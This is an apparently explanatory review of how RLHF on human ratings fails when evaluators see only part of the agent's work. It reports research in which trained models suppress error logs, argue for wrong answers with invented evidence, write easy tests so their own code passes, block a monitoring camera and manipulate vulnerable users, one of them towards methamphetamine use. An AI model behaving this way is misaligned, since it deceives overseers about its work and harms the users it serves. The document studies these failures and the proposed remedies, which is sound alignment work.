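Logging errors is the best policy, but RLHF selects the policy that suppresses them. RLHF would select open logging if the evaluator were more suspicious and put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, because the silent log would then look worse to her than an open failure. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agent's behaviour switched at the level of suspicion their formula predicts.

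### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The last two columns of the table explain the gap between the objectives. For any policy,

J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

A policy can therefore raise J_obs without raising J by making the evaluator overestimate more or underestimate less. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each case relative to a reference policy, here the truly best policy.

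*Deceptive inflation* occurs when the average overestimate and J_obs are both higher than under the reference policy. Suppressing errors is an example, since it raises the overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition involves only the evaluator's errors and the training objective, so it applies whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to mislead.

*Overjustification* occurs when a policy has a lower average underestimate than the reference policy but also a lower J. The evaluator is better informed, but not by enough to justify the loss in J. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with her adviser and spends all of it proving that she worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

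They prove that if one policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and another is optimal for J but not for J_obs, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows almost directly from the equation. The first policy, which RLHF selects, has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so it must produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

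Overjustification appears in the CUDA example when the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The agent then does best to stop after installing the drivers, which gives a J of 1, because attempting CUDA averages −2.5 even with open logging. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, she assigns a value of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stopped after the drivers. RLHF therefore selects the attempt with open logging, which will probably fail but shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

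No level of suspicion lets the evaluator avoid both failures here. RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors if her suspicion is below 5/6, and the pointless open attempt if it is above 5/6. Whenever CUDA's chance of success is between zero and one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping. This is because an agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while an agent that tries CUDA with errors suppressed leaves that log only if the attempt fails, and otherwise shows a real success.

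Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators average over everything that could have happened on a computer, which real evaluators do not do. They argue that this assumption is generous to the evaluator, so the problems should be at least as bad in practice. That is plausible, but a toy example cannot show how often they occur in real training.

### When ratings still determine the objective

The developer is partly at fault for treating the evaluator as if she saw everything. A developer who knew exactly what she believed after seeing each log could instead try to infer the true returns from her ratings.

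Whether this succeeds depends on the *ambiguity*, Lang and colleagues' term for the set of changes to the return function that would leave every perceived value the same. A change belongs to this set if changing the rewards of individual states could produce it and if, for every log, it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief. (In the paper's notation the set is ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B contains the beliefs and Γ adds up state rewards into returns.) If the set contains only zero, the ratings determine the return function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, several objectives fit the ratings equally well, and more ratings of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

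In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can infer from the ratings only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 10. But if the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, an objective that assigns 30 to a success with errors suppressed and −10 to a success with open logging predicts the same ratings, because its average is also 10. An agent trained on that objective would suppress errors, even though the developer had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

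Another of their examples has no such ambiguity. An agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work, worth another 5. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent installed NumPy or stopped after Python. A failed attempt subtracts 1 and always appears in the log.

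The developer can work out the value of stopping after Python from three logs that each have only one explanation. The return is 0 when the agent installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy, −1 when it fails to install NumPy without having installed Python, and 0 when it does nothing. Subtracting the second return from the first gives Python a value of 1, and adding this to the return for doing nothing gives 1 for stopping after Python. If the evaluator thinks that a silent log means success with probability 0.9, she values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. The developer now knows the 0.1, the 0.9 and the 1, so the only unknown is the 6.

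Modelling the evaluator's beliefs makes a large difference here. When NumPy installs successfully half the time, ordinary RLHF on these ratings produces an agent that stops after installing Python and gets credit for a NumPy installation it never tried. Training that includes the evaluator's beliefs produces the best policy, which is to try installing NumPy with the default log.

Lang and colleagues ran four such tests, two on each example. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the version that accounted for beliefs chose the best policy in all but the CUDA example with even odds. The CUDA example with a one-in-ten chance of success was also ambiguous, and they attributed the correct choice there to luck.

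Casper and colleagues' survey classed partial observability as a problem that better RLHF methods could address. They could if developers can show evaluators more, or if the ambiguity in the ratings happens to vanish. Otherwise, a better learning method needs information from elsewhere, such as assumptions about what people are likely to want. Lang and colleagues suggest supplementing many easily collected ratings from partial views with a few from full views, which take more effort to collect, or letting evaluators question the system about what they cannot see. The second idea requires a way to get truthful answers from the system, which remains an unsolved problem.

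### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces the possible histories of a computer with *features*, the general properties that people care about, because nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every history. In the paper's coding example, the features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The true value of a piece of code is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. Her rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features she believes the code has.

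To recover the evaluator's weights, the developer must know which features matter to her, how strongly each is present in the agent's actual work, and how strongly she believes each is present in what she saw. Any known restriction on her weights also helps. Her beliefs can reflect mistakes of understanding as well as missing information, since she may see all the code and still overlook a flaw in it.

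Suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. Because she believes that none of the four has a vulnerability, her ratings don't show how much she minds one. An objective that rewards vulnerabilities fits her ratings as well as the true objective does. Lang and Forré show that adding a fifth piece, with a vulnerability that she does notice, solves the problem. If she gives 2 to valid code and −3 to valid code with a vulnerability she has noticed, a vulnerability lowers her rating by 5. The developer can now correct her rating of the piece she misread from 2 to −3, even though she still thinks it is fine.

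In general, the ratings are sufficient if the developer can add and subtract the combinations of features the evaluator believes she has seen to produce every combination that could really occur. She can therefore miss some flaws, as long as she sometimes notices each kind. The method cannot recover her opinion of a kind of harm she never recognises, unless the developer already knows something about her weights.

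The method also demands a lot of the developer, who has to know that the misread code contains a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. The ratings then supply only the evaluator's values, and the facts have to come from another source. This is sensible if a reliable source exists, but oversight is hardest in cases where none does.

Lang and Forré propose that a large AI model could be this source. It would be given the full record of the agent's work, and its internal activations would serve as the features. A second version of the model would be given only what the evaluator saw, and should understand it only as well as she does. The developer would fit a linear formula that predicts her ratings from the second version's activations, then apply it to the first version's activations to estimate how good the work really is.

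If the evaluator only lacks information, the second version can be the same model without that information. If she also misunderstands things, the developer might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator or use an earlier, less capable training checkpoint. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. Even if a model imitates her answers, its activations may still represent the error she missed. They leave experiments to future work.

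#### If the model of her beliefs is wrong

Lang and Forré show that a developer can use an inexact model of the evaluator's mind if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They do not show what happens when a model only roughly meets these conditions.

Lang and colleagues show that, if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs about whole histories leads to an error in the inferred returns of at most a constant times its size, though the constant can be large. In the NumPy example, if the evaluator reads a silent log as a success with probability 0.9 and the developer assumes 0.8, the developer infers that Python and NumPy together are worth 6.6 instead of 6. If the true probability is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the inferred value is 3.5. The same error of 0.1 matters more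 in the second case because the ratings contain much less information about NumPy.

Large errors about what the evaluator saw can defeat the purpose. Suppose she rates vulnerable code as highly as safe code without noticing the vulnerability. A developer who believes she noticed it will naturally conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. Ordinary RLHF makes this mistake by default because it assumes that she sees everything.

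### Beliefs about what an agent can do

An evaluator may also have to guess what an agent will do next, because developers often show her only a short stretch of behaviour, and how good it is can depend on what follows. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver but dangerous for a mediocre one. An evaluator who prefers the short road because she expects the trained car to drive perfectly may help train a car that drives off the cliff.

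In a simpler version, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action leads to a second choice that wins or loses 10. If the evaluator believes the agent will choose correctly 80% of the time, she values the risky action at 6 and prefers it. If the trained agent actually chooses correctly 30% of the time, the action is worth −4. Although she saw the risky action clearly, her preference is then wrong only because she overestimated how often the agent would choose correctly.

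In a human study by Dandekar and colleagues, people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and priming them to think differently of the agent shifted those preferences. So two groups of annotators might label the same behaviour differently because one had heard that the agent was an early prototype. This makes evaluators' beliefs harder to model, because the beliefs can change with the instructions.

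It is also unclear how good evaluators should believe the agent will be. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best agent that training can produce, and that this agent may be far from perfect. In their simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results. They also prove that, under simplified conditions, an error of δ in the believed value of one action lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 this allows a loss of up to 100δ, so even a small misjudgement could cause a large loss over a long task. But an evaluator cannot know in advance how good the agent will become, partly because that depends on her labels.

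### Judging a procedure from text alone

Sometimes evaluators can't see how a system did its work. An auditor might tell an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant can agree, process them all in a single batch and return a summary that doesn't reveal this. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether people could tell the difference from the text. Ten raters without relevant expertise classified 29 matched pairs of sessions. They were shown what the system wrote but not its tool log. One rater turned out to have information about tool use, so Shin excluded them from the main result.

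The remaining nine raters hardly agreed with one another. Their *Fleiss' kappa* was 0.130, compared with 0.074 for all ten raters. This measure is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The system had followed the instructions in 15 of the items, but in none of these did a majority of the nine recognise that it had.

This is weak evidence about evaluators in general. Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, and raters may disagree because the categories confuse them. The score of 0 out of 15 more likely reflects a shared tendency to choose some other answer than pure guessing. With three categories, a majority that was right a third of the time would score zero only about once in 400 attempts. The raters' mistake on these items was to miss compliance where it existed, which is the opposite of false approval. The sample is also very small. Even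 if the 15 items were independent tests, a true success rate of 18% would produce a score of zero about one time in twenty.

Shin nevertheless concludes that no observer, human or AI, can reliably detect the difference from text. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, by which no analysis of a text can extract more information about a system's actions than the text contains. That is correct, but the theorem doesn't establish how much information the text contains. In Shin's preliminary data, six AI models judged the same 29 pairs from text and were right 40–53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for uniform guessing. So the text probably held some clues that the human raters missed. A program that checked the tool logs was right at least 95% of the time, although on an easier version of the question with two answers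 instead of three.

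## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

The harm from mistaken ratings depends on how well the evaluators judge and how strongly training optimizes for what they like.

### Approval instead of a goal

*Approval-directed agents* (2014), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case in which approval works well as a target. An agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, the usual alternative, takes whatever action it expects to produce the best outcome by some fixed measure.

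Christiano thought that mistakes would be easier to correct in an approval-directed agent. If a developer gives a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, fixing it will usually lead to worse outcomes by the agent's current measure, so the agent has a reason to stop her. An approval-directed agent has no such reason unless its overseer would approve of resistance. It also gains nothing by tricking the overseer today to get better ratings tomorrow, because the trick is itself an action and is judged only by what the overseer would think of it on reflection.

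The proposal assumes that Hugh, given time, can recognise a bad action, which requires knowing what the action would do. It also assumes that Arthur can predict Hugh's verdict, since Hugh cannot deliberate about every action. If Arthur becomes much more capable than Hugh, Hugh may reject an excellent action because he doesn't understand it. Christiano's answer was to give Hugh AI assistants, starting with simple ones and using each generation to help him judge the next.

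Hugh's rating after long thought is close to the deliberative value of an action. Ordinary RLHF trains on much quicker judgements.

### How optimisation changes the signal

A reward model can be accurate on the outputs a system produces today and still be a bad guide for changing the system. The reason lies in what RLHF does to the probability of each output. The developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty, λ times a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the effect of this on each output z with reward r(z):

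new probability of z ∝ old probability of z × exp(r(z)/λ)

A small λ means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation, which concentrates the model on the outputs with the highest reward.

Let q be the probability that an output is acceptable by the standard that matters when people use the system. If the reward equals q, Gans proves that training never lowers average acceptability, however strong it is. But real reward models also reward features such as a confident tone, which Gans represents by a spurious score s, so that

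r = αq + (1 − α)s

where α measures how closely the reward follows acceptability.

In his example α is 0.6 and the model can give three answers. Answer A has q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, answer B has q = 0.6 and s = 0.3, and answer C has q = 0.4 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Before training, however, the model hardly ever gives it. The formula above yields these results for different strengths of optimisation:

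| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training helps at first because it replaces B with A. Once B is gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing A with C. Below a λ of about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the original. The average reward still rises from row to row, so a developer who watches only the reward will see nothing wrong.

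Testing the reward model beforehand would not have helped much either. If the developer draws pairs of different answers from the original model, the reward model picks the more acceptable one 92% of the time, because nearly all the pairs consist of A and B. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the general rule that a little more optimisation raises true value only if true value and the reward model's score are positively correlated among the cases that current training favours. A correlation measured before training is weak evidence about the correlation among those cases.

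The developer could leave the model as it is, generate several answers each time and show the user the one with the highest reward. Gans favours this kind of design when objectives may change, since a developer can replace a scoring rule without retraining the model. But the design does not fix a bad score. With 4 candidates in the example, average acceptability is 0.84. With 19 or more it falls below the original 0.743, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include C, which is always chosen when present.

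Gans also considers ratings that are accurate but no longer fit how the model is used. Suppose a direct answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, and a hedged answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Raters who give helpfulness 80% of the weight and caution the rest prefer the direct answer by 0.78 to 0.66. Patients with a medical question might give helpfulness only 30%, and then they would prefer the hedged answer by 0.81 to 0.48. A model trained hard towards the raters' preference will hardly ever produce the answer the patients want.

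His advice for both problems is to optimise less strongly when the reward is doubtful. In the example, the best λ is about 0.03, but finding it requires the acceptability column, which a developer who relies on ratings doesn't have.

### Evaluators working against the clock

When a system exploits a flaw in its reward model, people may still notice the bad outputs and reject them. The danger is greater if those outputs also mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

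In one task, models chose between two answers to questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a dataset of coding challenges. Both tasks have a factual standard for what is acceptable. An answer was right if it matched the choice of several people who had worked without a time limit, and a program was right if it passed all the dataset's tests for the problem, 34 on average.

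Wen and colleagues trained one question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments (the "task-specific" reward), and another with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, since evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, almost as high as the correlation between human ratings (0.63).

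Then they had people judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

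| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approvals after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All evaluation errors before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All evaluation errors after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

A *false approval* is the approval of something that is wrong. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate of false approvals on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points for answers under the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance.

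These figures limit how strongly an approval can indicate that an answer is correct. Even if the evaluators had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been at most 2.4 (1 divided by 0.410) before training with the task-specific reward and 1.5 afterwards.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The models' outputs had changed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which exposed its error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, often with invented evidence that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators stopped trying to read it and relied on tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator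 wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and false approvals rose far less. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect.

#### The objection to the experiment

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work inspected its code and reran part of it. They concluded that the question-answering setup was too unrealistic to show what ordinary RLHF does. The reward models never received the passage the question was about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that average about 5,000. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened text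 was enough to settle the question, it rated the text insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

If a model cannot find the answer and its reward model cannot check it, training can improve little except the model's argument for its answer. The rerun supports this: the trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, as the answer to about 98% of the questions. The version the original team released from before this training already chose B 88.5% of the time.

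The three researchers then corrected the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also instructed the reward model to treat quotations that did not appear in the passage as unreliable. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to just over 70%. In the original setup, it had fallen slightly while the reward went up.

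In another run, the researchers shortened the passages again but kept the other corrections. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so few right answers, while the newer model or the new instructions may explain why accuracy stopped falling. The researchers didn't have the computing power to test those two changes separately.

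They tested only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. Their results show that the corrected training produces a more accurate model, but not whether people would be better at spotting its remaining errors. A model that is right 70% of the time could still argue very persuasively for its wrong answers the other 30% of the time. They were more cautious about the programming results. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

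#### The reply and what survives

The original researchers replied that they had made the reward flawed on purpose. They wanted to imitate judges who lack the time to check a long article, and judges in earlier studies of AI debate on the same dataset also could not see the text. They had never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it, and they pointed out that popular training software often cuts texts short. Their critics answered that none of these choices appears in the paper and that the judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

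The reply is a better defense of the reward model than of the shortened passages. A real judge with three minutes might read a fifth of the text, so a reward model that sees none of it exaggerates an actual limitation. But the judge's lack of time is no reason to show the model being trained only a tenth of the text, since a developer who wants right answers would let it read the whole passage.

The human judgements are still valid, and they show that people approved many more wrong answers after this training, although they tried as hard as before. The experiment therefore shows that training on plausibility can make errors harder to catch when the model has no good way to get the answer right. That could also happen in practice, on questions too hard for both the model and its raters. The experiment does not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large the effect is. The programming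 result is more reliable, but it depends on ten students and an automatic substitute for their ratings.

### When the raters are the users

A user, unlike a paid annotator, often rates answers about her own life and may want to hear that she is right. The critics of the experiment accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has already happened in commercial systems.

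In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, including some seeking therapeutic advice or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. In one conversation, a model encouraged a user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through his week. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

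Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. A model that encourages everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user, but one that encourages only the vulnerable users gains 0.02. A developer who checks a random sample of conversations will probably miss the harmful encouragement, since 98% of conversations are fine.

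Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety data to the training and having another AI model filter out bad conversations. Both measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Language models played the users and supplied their ratings, so the study shows that such training can produce manipulation but gives little evidence of how often real users would reward it.

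#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, strikingly *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong with the update, which combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably added to the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

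The checks before release also relied heavily on approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. So the same preference for agreeable answers may have shaped both the training and the comparison test.

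This is the clearest public case of the problem in a widely used product. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

#### Ratings of disempowering conversations

A larger body of ratings comes from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, asked whether such conversations could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's belief that the government is stalking her, declaring a user's partner a narcissist, or writing every message a user sends to a partner.

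The most common severe form was potential for false beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the sample average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. The pattern was similar across subjects.

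The ratings were different when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own rated the conversation well below average, while those who appeared to have adopted a false belief rated it above average. This makes sense because somebody who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but somebody who has come to believe in a conspiracy does not. The method of measurement also explains part of the difference, since the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify harmful actions.

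These data cannot show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, and people who choose to rate may differ from those who don't. The classifier also makes mistakes. But the data do show that users did not rate such conversations lower, so their ratings did not provide the safeguard a developer might have hoped for.

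Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass the users' preference on to a system trained with it. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those that scored highest on a standard Anthropic reward model, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection had no clear effect on the share of disempowering replies. The reward model appeared less biased than the raw user ratings, but it offered no protection. The prompts were artificial, and the AI model grading the replies sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

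#### Experiments on sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It also describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who received less sycophantic ones. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

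In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics in three experiments with 3,285 participants. A short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more, and tended to see them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as biased.

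These studies give much better evidence of cause than the ratings of Claude because the experimenters decided which chatbot people used. However, they measured attitudes and intentions soon after short conversations, not what people did weeks later. Feeling more certain of being right isn't necessarily harmful, since the person may be right. The harm is clearest where the chatbot endorsed people whatever they had done, because its endorsement then had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely have changed their minds.

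### Rating after the consequences

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the system's own words can shape that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), which shows evaluators the likely consequences before they rate the advice.

Imagine a customer who asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has a feature she needs. It doesn't. If the chatbot says that it does, she is delighted and gives 5 points out of 5, while an honest "no" gets 3. Training on these ratings teaches the chatbot to lie. With hindsight simulation, a model first continues the story: she buys the television, takes it home and finds the feature missing. Now she gives the lie 1 point, and the honest answer, which sent her to look for a different model, gets 4. (The ratings are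 invented.)

Nobody has to wait for a real purchase, and the system being trained can write the continuation itself. Liang, Hu and colleagues show in theory that this can work, because a system that makes false claims to a customer may still correctly predict what will happen to her. The rating then depends on the prediction rather than on her trust in the claim.

They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, using two ways of training on preferences. Ordinary RLHF produced systems that pleased users but served them badly. The systems trained with hindsight served users substantially better in simulations and in evaluations by people, and did better on general tests of truthfulness. Language models playing the customers provided the training feedback, in settings where customers soon discover a lie after buying.

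The approach requires an extra simulation for every rating, and more than one if outcomes depend partly on luck, since a single unlucky outcome can make good advice look bad. A harder problem is that the simulation must contain the harm and the evaluator must recognise it. A model that flatters a user about a quarrel may also predict that her partner will apologise. When a system hides a failed installation, as in deceptive inflation, the simulation helps only if it runs until the missing software matters. Hindsight also doesn't always correct a false belief. In the Claude conversations, most users who had acted on a distorted view of reality still believed it afterwards, so they might well have approved in hindsight.

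### Approving each step

On longer tasks, a system can exploit approval in a different way, by taking a step now that makes a later evaluation easier to pass. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the reward for doing so.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each step with the rewards that follow from it:

credit for step t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

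where γ again gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a_t, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be:

credit for step t = r_t + a_t

The overseer looks ahead when judging a step, but training gives the step no credit for setting up a high reward later unless the overseer can see at the time why the step is good. This brings training close to Christiano's proposal, in which each action is judged only by what the overseer thinks of it.

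In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so its reward went up while its programs got worse. Under MONA, the model got no credit for its tests when the program later passed them, and the overseer disapproved of tests that would catch few errors. The model trained this way did not learn to write easy tests.

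In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world had to push a single box into a hole. A camera was meant to stop the task once a box had gone in. An agent given ordinary training blocked the camera's view with one box so that it could deliver several others. An agent trained with MONA delivered one box, as intended. A third experiment, with loan applications, gave a similar result for reasoning that a model might pass from one step to the next in a code the overseer could not read. The overseer did not have to detect the trick in any of these cases, because the early step did not look useful for any legitimate reason.

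MONA does not stop a system from exploiting a flaw within one step. A persuasive wrong answer of the kind in Wen and colleagues' experiment wins approval immediately, so MONA would reward it just as RLHF does. The MONA experiments were small, included at most a few simple kinds of exploit, and used automated overseers to supply the approval.

MONA's main drawback is that it limits capability. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover a good strategy that nobody would have thought of, because it credits the steps that led to success. MONA credits an early step only if the overseer understands its value, so a brilliant move that puzzles the overseer gets no more credit than a pointless one. Developers can recover some of the lost capability by letting rewards count over a few steps, but this also rewards the system for learning tricks of that length. They also need a judgement for every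 step, and an agent that works for hours may take thousands of steps. If people rush those judgements, their approval will be no better a training signal than the hurried ratings MONA was meant to improve on.

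## Whether AI assistance improves human judgement

Christiano's idea of giving a human overseer AI assistants is an early form of *scalable oversight*, a set of methods that aim to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. These methods rely on checking often being easier than producing, and easier still when someone says where to look. A programmer cannot audit ten thousand lines of code in an afternoon, but if a critic points to line 312, she can confirm that it sends a password to the wrong address.

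### Critique, debate and division of labour

In *critique*, one model produces an answer and another model, or a second copy of the first, lists the answer's flaws. The evaluator reads both, checks the alleged flaws and then rates the answer. A good critique makes her give more weight to a difference she would have overlooked. The method assumes that she can tell real flaws from imaginary ones once they are pointed out, because if she accepts every criticism, her rating reflects the critic's opinion instead of her own.

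In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question. Each defends its own answer and attacks the other's for a fixed number of turns, and then a judge who knows less than either model picks a winner. In training, the winner gets the reward. For example, two models could have argued in front of Grigorev about whether "terraform destroy" was safe. If one had said that the command would remove only the duplicates, the other could have replied that the agent had replaced the state file, which now listed the live database. Grigorev could have settled this by opening one file, without reviewing the whole migration. Debate assumes that when the models are equally capable, true claims are easier to defend in front of the judge than false ones. If that is correct, a model trained to win learns to argue for the truth.

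In a *division of labour*, an AI rater judges every case and reports its confidence. The developer accepts the high-confidence ratings and sends the other cases to people. This works only if people are more accurate than the AI on some cases and the AI's confidence shows which ones.

### Experiments up to 2024

Casper and colleagues' survey describes evaluators who missed most of the critical errors in summaries even with unlimited time, so they needed some other kind of help. The first tests of AI assistance gave mixed results. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than people or the model alone. CriticGPT, a critic model from 2024, did better than individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, adding a person did not improve on the model alone.

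A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is mainly for.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2022 experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. With the same kind of hidden text, Khan and colleagues (2024)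 found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when they argued for the wrong answer.

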